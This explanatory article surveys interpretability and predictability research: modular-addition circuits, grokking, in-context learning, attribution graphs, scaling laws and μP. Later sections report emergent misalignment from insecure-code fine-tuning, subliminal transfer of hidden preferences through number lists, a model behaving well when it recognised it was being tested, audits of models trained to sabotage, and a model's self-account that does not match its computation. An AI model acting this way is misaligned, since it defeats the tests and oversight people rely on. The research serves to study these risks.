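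The network places the numbers around a circle, much as language models do with the days of the week. Modulo 7, the number n sits n/7 of the way round, so adding numbers means adding angles. For example, to add 5 and 4, the network adds five sevenths of a turn to four sevenths. The result is one full turn and two sevenths, which is the position of 2.

The network stores each position as a cosine and a sine, and adding these coordinates does not add the angles. Two trigonometric identities do:

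cos(A + B) = cos A × cos B − sin A × sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A × cos B + cos A × sin B

The number 5 has the coordinates (−0.22, −0.97) and 4 has (−0.90, −0.43). The identities give (−0.22, 0.97), which are the coordinates of 2.

A weighted sum can't multiply two inputs, so this step needs the nonlinear parts of the network. The attention and MLP layers compute the products approximately. After that, weighted sums are enough. If C is the angle of a possible answer c, the network scores that answer by

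cos(A + B − C) = cos(A + B) × cos C + sin(A + B) × sin C

For each answer, cos C and sin C are constants, so the network can store them as weights. The score is highest when C matches A + B. The second column below shows the scores for 5 + 4 modulo 7. The third column shows the scores from a second wave, which goes round the circle twice as fast.

| Possible answer | First wave | Second wave | Total |
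|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

One wave ranks the right answer first, but adding the second increases its lead over the runner-up from 0.38 to 1.60. Extra waves help more when there are 113 possible answers, because the slowest wave alone would give the right answer a score of 1 and its neighbours 0.998. Nanda's network uses five faster waves, which complete 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 cycles as the number goes from 0 to 113. If all five had equal strength, the right answer would score 5 and its neighbours about −2.

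The ablations support this account. Removing any one of the five waves from the output scores greatly increased the loss, while removing everything except the five reduced it by 70%. The waves reach the output through only ten directions in the neurons' activity, a cosine and a sine for each wave. When the researchers removed those ten directions, the network did worse than guessing. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single wave, and replacing all 433 with their formulas raised the loss by only 3%. The account leaves out 79 neurons and only approximates the others, but it explains nearly all of what the network does.

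### What happened before the sudden improvement

The same network provides a well-understood case of grokking, which Power and colleagues first reported in 2022. The network soon classified all its training pairs correctly but did badly on the test pairs. Its test accuracy rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data.

Nanda and colleagues used the circuit to find out what had changed in the meantime. They measured how well the network did on all pairs using only the five waves, and how well it did on the training pairs without them:

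| Passes through the data | Loss using only the five waves | Training loss without the five waves | Ordinary test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | stays high | falls | stays high |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | starts to fall | rises | stays high |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | keeps falling | levels off | drops suddenly |

In the first phase, the network memorised the training pairs without using the waves. In the second, it came to depend on the waves for the same pairs, although its ordinary training and test losses barely moved. The circuit was therefore in place well before test accuracy rose. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) attributes this delay to noise from the memorised solution, which interfered with the general one. In the third phase, weight decay removed the memorised solution.

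Weight decay favours the circuit because it fits the training pairs with smaller weights than memorisation does. With less weight decay, the networks took much longer to grok, and with no regularisation they never did. With enough training data, the delay disappeared, and training and test loss fell together. In this task, the networks came to generalise rather than memorise largely because of a penalty the engineers had chosen, together with the amount of data.

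These measurements can't serve as an early warning, because the researchers had to analyze the finished network to learn which five waves to measure. They also had no way to predict when the drop would come.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that networks trained with different settings learn different circuits for the same task. One-layer transformers use a handful of waves, but networks with only an MLP layer use about half as many waves as there are numbers, which would be 56 for arithmetic modulo 113. Nanda's circuit therefore explains only one kind of network that does modular addition. The paper also cites work linking grokking in similar networks to the wide margins described earlier. *A Toy Model of Universality* extends Nanda's explanation to other operations, such as carrying out one reordering of a list after another,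 by replacing rotations with more general matrices.

None of this explains why gradient descent finds waves. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) addresses that question for two-layer networks. It attributes the waves to a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which the random starting weights help determine which features dominate.

### A gradient step inside attention

Some transformers carry out linear regression themselves. A language model that sees a few French words with their English translations can often translate the next one without any change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. To study it in a simple setting, they train transformers on prompts that contain inputs x₁, x₂ and so on, their answers, and a new input whose answer the transformer has to predict. Each prompt uses new regression weights, so the transformer can't memorise them and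 has to infer the relationship from the examples.

Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed that one attention layer can do this by performing a step of gradient descent. Suppose a regression starts with all its weights at zero and takes one step on N examples. If the loss is half the mean squared error, the new weights are

w = (learning rate / N) × (y₁x₁ + y₂x₂ + … + y_N x_N)

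and the prediction for a new input x is

w · x = (learning rate / N) × (y₁(x₁ · x) + y₂(x₂ · x) + … + y_N(x_N · x))

The second formula is a weighted sum of the answers, with larger weights for answers whose inputs more closely resemble the new input. Attention computes the same kind of sum, with larger weights for earlier positions that better match the new position. The correspondence is exact for linear attention, which leaves out the softmax function that ordinary attention applies to the match scores.

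Suppose the prompt contains the input (1, 0) with the answer 2 and the input (0, 1) with the answer 3. With a learning rate of 2, the prediction for (1, 1) is 2 × 1 + 3 × 1 = 5, which is right. But if the second example is (1, 1) with the answer 5, the weights after one step are a multiple of 2 × (1, 0) + 5 × (1, 1) = (7, 5). The true weights are (2, 3), so no learning rate gives the right predictions for all inputs. One step does not correct for the overlap between the two inputs, as the normal equations do.

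Von Oswald and colleagues tested whether training makes attention perform a gradient step, as it is capable of doing. They trained a layer of linear attention on prompts with ten examples and ten inputs. Its predictions were almost identical to those of one gradient step with the best learning rate. After a correction for scale, its weights nearly matched those the researchers had worked out by hand, and averaging the two sets gave a layer that worked equally well. The trained layer also failed in the same way as gradient descent when the inputs were larger than in training. The similar weights and failures are stronger evidence than matching predictions alone, since different procedures can give the same answers on familiar inputs.

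*One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that a gradient step gives such a layer the lowest possible loss on this kind of training data. The result depends partly on how the inputs are distributed. Even when the right answers are a nonlinear function of the inputs, the best layer still performs a gradient step on a linear regression.

Von Oswald's five-layer transformers had lower errors than five steps of plain gradient descent, because each layer also shrank the inputs, most strongly in the directions where they varied most. Suppose the total squared size of the inputs is 4 in one direction and 1 in another. Multiplying the first coordinate by 0.6 and the second by 0.9 changes these totals to 1.44 and 0.81. The loss then curves more evenly in the two directions, so gradient descent reaches the minimum faster. With this shrinking added and a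 learning rate tuned for each layer, gradient descent matched the trained transformers almost perfectly.

These networks are simpler than language models. When the researchers put back softmax and normalisation, the match with gradient descent was worse, though still good. When each example's input and answer arrived as separate tokens, the first layer of a two-layer transformer seemed to copy each answer next to its input, and the second then performed the gradient step. For nonlinear tasks, an MLP layer can first compute features, and the attention step then performs regression on them. The researchers suggested that language models learn from prompts in a similar way, but expected their findings to explain only part of a complex process.

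### How close a transformer comes to least squares

Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, trained a more standard transformer, with 12 layers, softmax attention and 9.5 million parameters. The regression problems had 20 inputs and no noise, so ordinary least squares finds the exact weights from 20 examples. The transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, on a scale where always predicting zero has an error of 1.

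Memorization can't explain these results. The transformer saw 32 million sets of weights during training, but using the closest set for each new prompt would give an error of about 0.2. A transformer trained on only 10,000 sets did about as well as the original.

The transformer also shares the weaknesses of least squares. With fewer than 20 examples, many sets of weights fit, and the transformer's predictions were close to those of the minimum-norm solution. When the researchers added noise to the answers, the transformer's error rose near 20 examples and then fell again, the same double descent seen in unregularised regression.

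But the transformer had learned a procedure for the prompts it trained on, not least squares in general. Least squares with 40 noiseless examples is exact whatever the units, so multiplying all the inputs or all the weights by a constant makes no difference to it. The transformer was much more sensitive:

| Scale | Error with rescaled inputs | Error with rescaled weights |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 0.30 | 0.0012 |
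| One half | 0.013 | 0.0008 |
| Unchanged | 0.0006 | 0.0006 |
| Double | 0.043 | 0.0016 |
| Triple | 0.58 | 0.0278 |

It also fell behind when the inputs varied far more in some directions than in others. It kept up with least squares for the first ten examples, and then its error stopped falling.

Specialising in the training prompts can also help. When only three of the 20 true weights were nonzero, a transformer trained on such problems beat least squares and nearly matched Lasso, a regression method designed for such problems. After ten examples, its error was 0.09, compared with 0.08 for Lasso. Garg and colleagues did not look inside their transformers, so these results show which regression methods the transformers resemble, but not how they compute the answers. It was still unknown whether large language models learn from prompts in this way.

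### Attribution graphs

Unlike the network Nanda's team studied, a language model has no single task, and nobody can list all its inputs. Researchers at Anthropic therefore trace one prediction at a time. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) first replaces the MLP layers with a transcoder. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder but learns to predict an MLP layer's output from the layer's input, so its features can replace the neurons' computation. Each feature takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on a typical token.

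In a smaller 18-layer model, swapping the MLPs for transcoder features changed the most likely next word on half of a set of test prompts. To correct for such errors, the researchers add a term for each prompt equal to the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's output. They also freeze the attention patterns and the normalisation at the values they had on that prompt, as Golden did. The adjusted model then gives exactly the same output as the original.

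Freezing also makes the effects between features linear. The effect of one feature on another is

effect = activation of the first feature × weight from the first to the second

and the effects on a feature add up to the sum that it compares with its threshold. Suppose a feature for answers ending in 5 receives 4 from a feature for "6 + 9", −0.5 from another feature and 1.5 from the error term. The total is 5, and the explanation has the same form as the estate agent's explanation of a price. A graph of all these effects, from the words of the prompt to the output, is an attribution graph. It can have millions of connections even for a short prompt, so the researchers remove the weaker ones. This usually cuts the number of features tenfold while giving up about a fifth of the explained behaviour.

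The error terms keep the totals right but don't show how the model produced them. Nothing in the graph leads into an error term, so researchers can't trace the computation back any further from there. When the researchers traced how a model refused a request, written in scrambled letters, for malware, error terms made up almost everything in the graph at the scrambled words, and they couldn't find out what had led to the refusal.

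### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph shows two main routes to the answer. On one, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for that combination, which activates features for sums ending in 5. On the other, features for the approximate size of each number lead to a feature for sums near 92. Together, the two routes give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

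The feature for the combination "6 + 9" is necessary because of the limits of weighted sums. Suppose a feature had to detect a sum of 5 directly from the two numbers. Its weighted totals for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 would add up to the same amount as those for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, since both pairs of problems contain the same numbers. If the first two totals were above the threshold, at least one of the last two would be as well, so the feature would also be active for a sum of 4 or 6. The model overcomes this obstacle as it does in XOR, with an intermediate layer of features.

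To test the graph, the researchers changed features in the original model. When they reversed the sign of the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last digit. The route for approximate size was mostly unaffected. Doing the same to the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, not the 92 expected from adding 6 to 6, so the graph is better at predicting which part of the answer will change than at predicting the new digit.

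The companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), reports that the "6 + 9" feature was also active in text that did not ask for a sum. In a list of academic references, for example, the model used it to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. Replacing the feature with the one for "9 + 9" changed the prediction to 1998. This is good evidence that the feature performs a general step in addition, because the researchers had found it in a different kind of text.

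The last-digit route resembles both Nanda's circuit and the period-ten waves that Feucht found in Llama using probes. But Haiku also has features for numbers that start with particular digits, and waves do not describe these features well. Ameisen and colleagues conclude that the model combines several partial methods, almost none of which gives the full answer before the last few layers.

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude how it got 95. Claude described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. But the researchers traced the answer 95 in that conversation and found the same features as before. They attribute the mismatch to training. Claude learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, while gradient descent shaped the circuit that adds, and nothing required the two to agree. The graph is a simplification, but experiments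 on the model support its two routes, while Claude's explanation has no such support.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even in those cases the explanations cover only a small part of what the model does.

A transcoder can give the right outputs through different computations from those in the original model. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by making the same change in both models. One layer later, the effects pointed in broadly similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. Researchers therefore have to treat a graph as a hypothesis and check it on the original model.

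The graphs also omit inactive features, although an answer may depend on a feature having been suppressed. Haiku has features for declining to answer, and familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model invents an answer about an unfamiliar person, researchers need to know why those features were inactive, and they have to guess in advance which inactive features to include.

Freezing attention hides the most, because the graph then can't show why the model attended to a particular word. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and a later sentence ends with "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally", but doesn't show that attention selected that word because "Aunt" came before it. When the model picks option B in a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph shows only that something marked B as correct, not how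 the model identified 1945 as the right year.

Attention is harder to trace because each match score depends on pairs of features, one at each of two positions. If each position has 235 active features, any two positions have over 55,000 pairs. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method that explains attention patterns through these pairs and adds the results to the graphs.

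Other groups can now check this kind of work. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software for making attribution graphs of open models. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring these graphs, has published replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations, including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind. Arora and colleagues traced circuits through neurons instead, which avoids the transcoder's errors.

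### When a large weight means nothing

An attribution graph explains one prediction, just as a local formula describes one region of a ReLU network. To understand a model on every input, an engineer would rather read its weights, which are the same for all prompts. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) tried this on a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters.

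They began by calculating the "virtual weight" between every two parts that can affect each other, such as an input token and an output token. A virtual weight is the product of all the matrices on the path between two parts, so it measures how strongly one raises or lowers the other. This expanded the model's 2.9 million parameters into 331 million virtual weights.

Many of these weights don't reflect anything useful the model has learned. The token "IN", for example, has a virtual weight to each of 4,096 output tokens, but it acts on them through a residual stream with only 256 entries, so training can't set all 4,096 weights independently. When training makes one token more likely to follow "IN", it also changes the scores of other tokens whose vectors happen to overlap with that token's. Turner and colleagues call a virtual weight interference if it worsens the model's behaviour or has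 no real effect on it.

For example, the largest virtual weight from "IN" is to the ending "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so any effect this weight has on predictions there makes them worse. The model still completes "ACETYLCHOLIN" with an "E". The part of its computation that comes directly from the current token and position gives its highest score to "Mrs", the attention layer to "ely", and the MLP to "ATION". "E" gets the highest total score because all three parts score it fairly high, while each part's highest-scoring ending gets little added to its score by the other two.

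To distinguish useful weights from interference, the researchers gave each weight two scores. Effectiveness estimates how much removing the weight would change the model's output probabilities. For a weight w from an input token to an output token, it is

½ × w² × average of p × (1 − p)

where p is the probability that the model gives the output token. The average covers all positions in the text and counts zero wherever the input token is absent. Helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when the weight is removed, so a negative value means that the weight does harm. Two invented weights show how these scores can differ from the size of a weight. The scores are averages over the positions where the input token appears:

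| Weight | Probability of the output token | How often that token is correct | Effectiveness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.00001 | never | 0.00008 | −0.00001 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 30% of the time | 0.105 | 0.09 |

The larger weight has less than a thousandth of the smaller one's effect, because the rest of the model has already made the larger weight's token almost impossible. In the real model, the weight from "IN" to "utions" was about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". Ranking by effectiveness moved the weight to "E" up to second place, behind the weight to "T", which is more likely to follow "IN".

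A large weight can also mislead when another weight cancels its effect. One feature was active mainly on line breaks in computer code, but among its incoming weights from the current token and its position in the text, the largest all came from position. Position also reached the feature through attention, and the two contributions almost cancelled. The weight from the line break was positive but small, so its size gave little sign of what the feature detects. The strongest negative weights came from other kinds of blank space. The explanation was that attention signalled that the text was code, and the negative weights mostly stopped the feature from responding to that signal at other blank space.

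Large weights are not always misleading. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights led to Chinese punctuation and parts of Chinese characters, and they were helpful. But the size of a weight doesn't show whether it is helpful or misleading. Effectiveness is a better guide. The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, but helpful and harmful ones were mixed together in the middle of the ranking.

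Most of the virtual weights matter little. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss by only 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. But keeping just 1%, roughly the number of parameters in the original model, made the predictions much worse.

There are still too many weights to read. Turner and colleagues estimated the helpfulness of 7,765 sampled weights and found that nearly half helped at least slightly. The most helpful 2.4% accounted for 90% of the total benefit, but in the full model that would be about 8 million weights. Getting 99% of the benefit would take about 45 million. Measuring every weight's helpfulness would have taken too much computation even for this tiny model, and the researchers don't expect their scores to scale well to the largest models. They suspect that the weights would be sparser with different units, such as languages or parts of speech instead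 of single tokens, but they have not yet found a set that works.

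## What engineers can and cannot predict about a model

The estate agent can predict what the pricing formula will do before using it, including that it will give a negative price for a 30-square-metre flat eight kilometres out. Predictions are a stricter test of understanding than explanations, because anyone can fit an explanation to a known result. Engineers who build language models would like to predict a larger model's loss and abilities, and how further training will change it. They would also like to know that it will never do certain things.

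### How low the loss will be

Engineers can forecast the loss of a large model fairly well before they train it. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes and fitted this formula to the results:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. The constant 1.69 is the estimated loss of a model with unlimited size and data, which is above zero because nobody can predict every next word. For 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the other two terms are 0.083 and 0.163, so the formula gives a loss of about 1.94. Making both the model and the text ten times larger takes roughly a hundred times as much computation and lowers the predicted loss to 1.81.

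Formulas of this kind are called scaling laws. A linear regression with fixed columns can produce one too. Suppose the right answer is a sum of contributions from independent directions, and the k-th direction contributes k^(−1−a) to its variance. A model with N weights learns the first N directions and misses the rest, so its error is

(N+1)^(−1−a) + (N+2)^(−1−a) + … ≈ 1 / (a × N^a)

With a = 0.5, the error is 0.2 for 100 weights and 0.02 for 10,000. Too little data has a similar effect if only the n strongest directions can be learned from n examples. Too little training time does too, because a linearised network learns its strong components first. If the components' strengths fall as k^(−b), the network has learned about t^(1/b) of them by time t, and the error falls as t^(−a/b).

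This derivation produces a power law because it assumes one. The assumption is reasonable because, as Simon and colleagues point out, many kinds of images and sounds have power-law spectra, and word frequencies follow a power law in many languages. But a network changes its features during training, so nobody can determine the right value of a from the raw data alone. Rival explanations of scaling laws start from the dimension of the data or from superposition, and the exponents may also depend on the architecture and the optimiser. According to Simon and colleagues, no theory can yet reliably predict the exponents in realistic settings. Engineers measure them on small models and extrapolate, much as astronomers used Kepler's laws to predict planets' positions before Newton explained those laws.

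### Settings that carry over to larger models

Extrapolating from small models to a large one assumes that the large one trains as well as the small ones did, which depends on settings such as the learning rate. Engineers can't try twenty learning rates on a model that takes months to train, and in a standard network the best learning rate falls as the layers get wider.

A wider network can need a smaller learning rate. Adam, a common optimiser for language models, moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at every step, whatever the size of the gradient. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs of size 1 and the learning rate is 0.001. If every weight moves in the direction that raises the neuron's sum, the sum rises by 1. With 10,000 inputs it rises by 10, which may make training fail. Dividing the learning rate by ten brings the change back to 1. The random starting weights also need to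 be smaller in a wider network, but by a smaller factor, because random terms mostly cancel and their sum grows only with the square root of the width.

Yang and colleagues turned this reasoning into a set of rules called μP, for "maximal update parameterisation". The rules write the learning rate as

learning rate = η₀ × width^c

Engineers get the exponent c from theory (it is −1 in the example) and η₀ from experiments on a small model. In an experiment that Simon and colleagues reproduce, the best learning rate for transformers fell with width under the standard rules but stayed almost constant under μP. An engineer can therefore tune a narrow model, which takes less compute, and copy the settings to a wide one. Simon and colleagues also explain that some of the exponents that let a very wide network learn without diverging freeze its features, as in lazy training, while others, including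 those of μP, let the features change.

Another rule relates batch size to learning rate. With plain stochastic gradient descent, doubling both barely changes the course of training for a given number of examples. For optimisers such as Adam, the theoretical rule is to multiply the learning rate by √2 when the batch size doubles.

These are among the clearest cases of theory improving practice, but the theory behind μP describes what happens as the width goes to infinity and doesn't predict how wide a network must be before the best settings stop changing. Experiments suggest that they stop changing early as width increases, and Simon and colleagues describe the explanation as incomplete.

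### Which abilities the model will have

The loss is an average over all kinds of text, so an accurate forecast of it can leave the model's abilities open. Tasks with many steps are especially hard to forecast. Suppose a task has 100 steps and the model must get every one right:

| Error rate per step | Chance of finishing the task |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.003% |
| 2% | 13% |
| 1% | 37% |
| 0.5% | 61% |
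| 0.1% | 90% |

A model's error rate can improve smoothly while an ability seems to appear suddenly. If a task requires 100 independent steps to all be correct, and an engineer's forecast of a 1% error rate per step is off by up to a factor of two in either direction, the chance of success could be anywhere from 13% to 61%.

In 2023, OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. It also predicted the model's pass rate on a set of programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth. Both predictions were close. OpenAI warned, however, that some abilities remained hard to predict. On one task, for example, larger models had been doing worse until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

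Forecasts of the whole field have been less accurate. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute collected predictions of whether AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI experts gave this an 8.6% chance, and forecasters with strong track records gave it 2.3%. AI reached the standard in July 2025. When the institute checked the predictions that year, it found that both groups had also underestimated progress on three standard benchmarks. These forecasts were harder to make than OpenAI's because they depended on future spending and inventions as well as on how models scale.

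Companies still learn about some important abilities by testing finished models. In 2025, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had become much better at recognising when it was being tested. In December 2026, Lindsey reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Both abilities make a model harder to check, so it would have been useful to know about them in advance.

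### Fine-tuning on insecure code

Fine-tuning can change a model's behavior on subjects that its fine-tuning examples don't cover. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant supplies insecure code without warning the user. The resulting model praised dictators and recommended crimes in conversations unrelated to programming. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) puts the rate of such answers at 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on a set of 48 that Betley's team had fixed in advance.

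Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. In their control experiment, the assistant wrote the same insecure code for users who wanted it for a security course, and most of the broad misalignment disappeared. The code therefore can't be the whole cause, because the two experiments differed in the apparent intention behind it.

The leading explanation is that a language model learns to represent many kinds of character from its original training text. A malicious character is more likely than a helpful one to supply insecure code without a warning, so fine-tuning on such code strengthens the malicious character, which then affects the model's answers to other questions. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) supports this with evidence from a sparse autoencoder. The feature that best steered the original model towards misalignment was most active on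 quotations from morally questionable characters, and OpenAI named it the "toxic persona".

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found similar features in four open models. Steering with single features made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time and brought misaligned models almost back to normal. The web documents that activated these features most included many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those stories did not reliably make a model misaligned, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a model had written from the same content did. Knowing the persona explanation and a dataset's subject was therefore not enough to predict whether training on it would make a model misaligned.

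*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes a second process, in which fine-tuning also makes the model's portrayal of characters cruder and more black-and-white.

Nadaf tested whether the persona directions exist before fine-tuning. Nadaf gave Qwen2.5-14B identical responses after two instructions, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as careful, and recorded the difference in the residual stream. The directions for four unrelated subjects, including code, overlapped more than 600 times as much as random ones would. When Nadaf removed these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions made no difference. Adding the directions to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. This is strong evidence that the fine-tuning used something already in the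 model. Removing the directions is less promising as a remedy, because it also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training examples.

Nadaf also tried to predict the damage using only the first training step, by calculating how far that step would favour misaligned answers over aligned ones. Across questions, this estimate correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 with the shift Nadaf measured later in training. However, it mostly shows which questions have answers that shift easily, and it poorly predicts which datasets are dangerous. A first step on harmless conversations pointed further towards misalignment than a first step on insecure code did.

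The finished models were no easier to predict. Nadaf's models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8–5.2% of the time, and those trained on the educational version did so 4.5–8.0% of the time. Betley had found more misalignment with the insecure code. Nadaf used a smaller model from a different family, and engineers have no theory for telling which of these differences matters.

### Preferences hidden in numbers

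In emergent misalignment, a person reading the training examples can see that something is wrong with them. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described a case where the examples look harmless. They gave a "teacher" model a preference for owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They then removed everything except the numbers from its output and fine-tuned a "student" copy of the original model on them. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12% before the fine-tuning. This effect, which they called subliminal learning, generally did not occur when the teacher and the student had started from different models.

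They also gave a mathematical argument for why a shared starting point matters. Suppose a teacher model and a student model each have one weight, w, which starts at 1. In both, the preference for owls is 2w and another output is 3w. Training raises the teacher's w to 1.1, so its preference rises to 2.2 and its other output to 3.3. A student trained only to match the 3.3 must also move w to 1.1, which raises its preference to 2.2. If the student's other output were −3w instead, matching 3.3 would move w to −1.1 and its preference to −2.2.

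The same holds for a network of any size, for one small step. Let θ₀ be the shared starting weights, θ₀ + d the teacher's weights after a small change, and J the matrix that records how fast each output responds to each weight. The teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about Jd. If the student takes one gradient step on half the squared difference, with learning rate η, its weights change by

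step = η × JᵀJd

and the overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

d · step = η × |Jd|²

A squared length can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever inputs it trains on. If d was a gradient step that lowered some loss for the teacher, the student's step also lowers that loss or leaves it unchanged.

*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment with a teacher network and a student network that start from the same initial weights. Each has ten outputs for recognising digits and some extra outputs with no purpose. The teacher is trained to recognise digits. The student is trained only to copy the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise, yet it ends up recognising digits much better than chance. Li and colleagues show that the number of extra outputs limits how much the student can learn, since each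 one reveals a single combination of the changes in the teacher's hidden features. Noise works better than real pictures because it tests the hidden layers in more directions.

The argument guarantees only the student's first step. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) notes that a teacher that has changed more gives a clearer signal, but the student may recover a smaller share of that change. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) presents evidence from 100 runs of the digit experiment that the student's steps keep pointing in the right direction.

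For language models, the argument fits less well. In the version that Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, studied, the teacher gets its preference from a written instruction, so its weights haven't changed at all and d is zero. The student also learns from sampled numbers instead of the teacher's full outputs. Nief and colleagues found that the effect depends on the rank of the LoRA matrices, which limits how many directions the fine-tuning can change in each layer. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B and a preference for wolves:

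| LoRA rank | Answers that mention wolves |
|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 8.9% |
| 2 | 1.0% |
| 8 | 20.8% |
| 32 | 50.4% |
| 128 | 37.1% |
| 512 | 10.3% |

When Nief and colleagues trained all the weights, the effect disappeared. It also nearly disappeared when the instructions at the start of the conversation differed between training and testing. At rank 32, leaving out the standard sentence "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud" cut the rate from 50.4% to 12.9%. Much of the effect came from what the fine-tuned layers did at the word "Qwen". They think the student learns to add a vector there that helps it reproduce the teacher's numbers and also happens to carry the preference.

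*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reaches a similar view and also finds no effect from full fine-tuning in three models. Plain gradient descent fitted the numbers about as well as Adam but did not transfer the preference. This result is awkward for the one-step argument, which is about plain gradient descent, but doesn't contradict it. The argument is only that the student doesn't move away from the teacher, and a step toward the teacher can be too small to notice.

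*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) proposes instead that the teacher acts like a random network that scrambles its preference into the numbers, and that only a student with the same internal structure can recover it. This would explain why shuffling the numbers destroys the effect.

It is not yet known whether subliminal learning depends on LoRA. Cloud and colleagues found it most reliably in OpenAI's models, which they fine-tuned through a service whose methods OpenAI doesn't publish. No one can yet predict which preferences will transfer from one model to another, either. In Qwen, a preference for cats transferred best at LoRA rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64, while one for dolphins did not transfer at all.

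### Showing that a behaviour is absent

One example is enough to show that a model can do something harmful, but showing that it never will requires checking every input or finding a proof that covers all of them. An engineer can check the XOR network completely because it has only four possible inputs. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁴⁷ possible prompts of ten tokens, which is far too many to check.

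Engineers can use random tests to estimate an upper limit on how often a model fails. If a model passes n independent tests, its failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. After 10,000 passed tests, the rate could still be 0.03%, or 3,000 failures a day in a service that handles ten million requests a day. The limit applies to real use only if the tests resemble real use and the model behaves the same way in both.

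The second assumption failed for Claude Sonnet 4.5. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that the model's rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become good at noticing tests and behaved well when it did. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a vector for this awareness from the activations, the rate rose to about 8%. The increase shows that the 0% was misleading, but 8% does not measure how the model behaves in ordinary use, because subtracting the vector changed the model and only partly suppressed its awareness.

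Companies can also test their audits on models trained to misbehave. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* reports a trial from January 2026 in which the company's pre-release audits caught models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage it overtly, though covert sabotage would be harder to catch.

Looking inside the model doesn't yet solve the problem. Attribution graphs explain only part of a computation, so they can miss something in the rest. Nadaf's experiments suggest that repairs may not be reliable either. After Nadaf edited a misaligned model's weights to remove the persona directions, it took no more steering than before to bring the misalignment back. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, saw no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking. A reader's notes on the conversation, *Interview Neel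 Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, quote Nanda as ruling out the robust guarantees that some people want from the field.

Engineers can search a large model for a specific behaviour, estimate how often it occurs on a given kind of prompt, and sometimes find its cause, but they cannot prove that the behaviour is absent.

### A mechanics of learning

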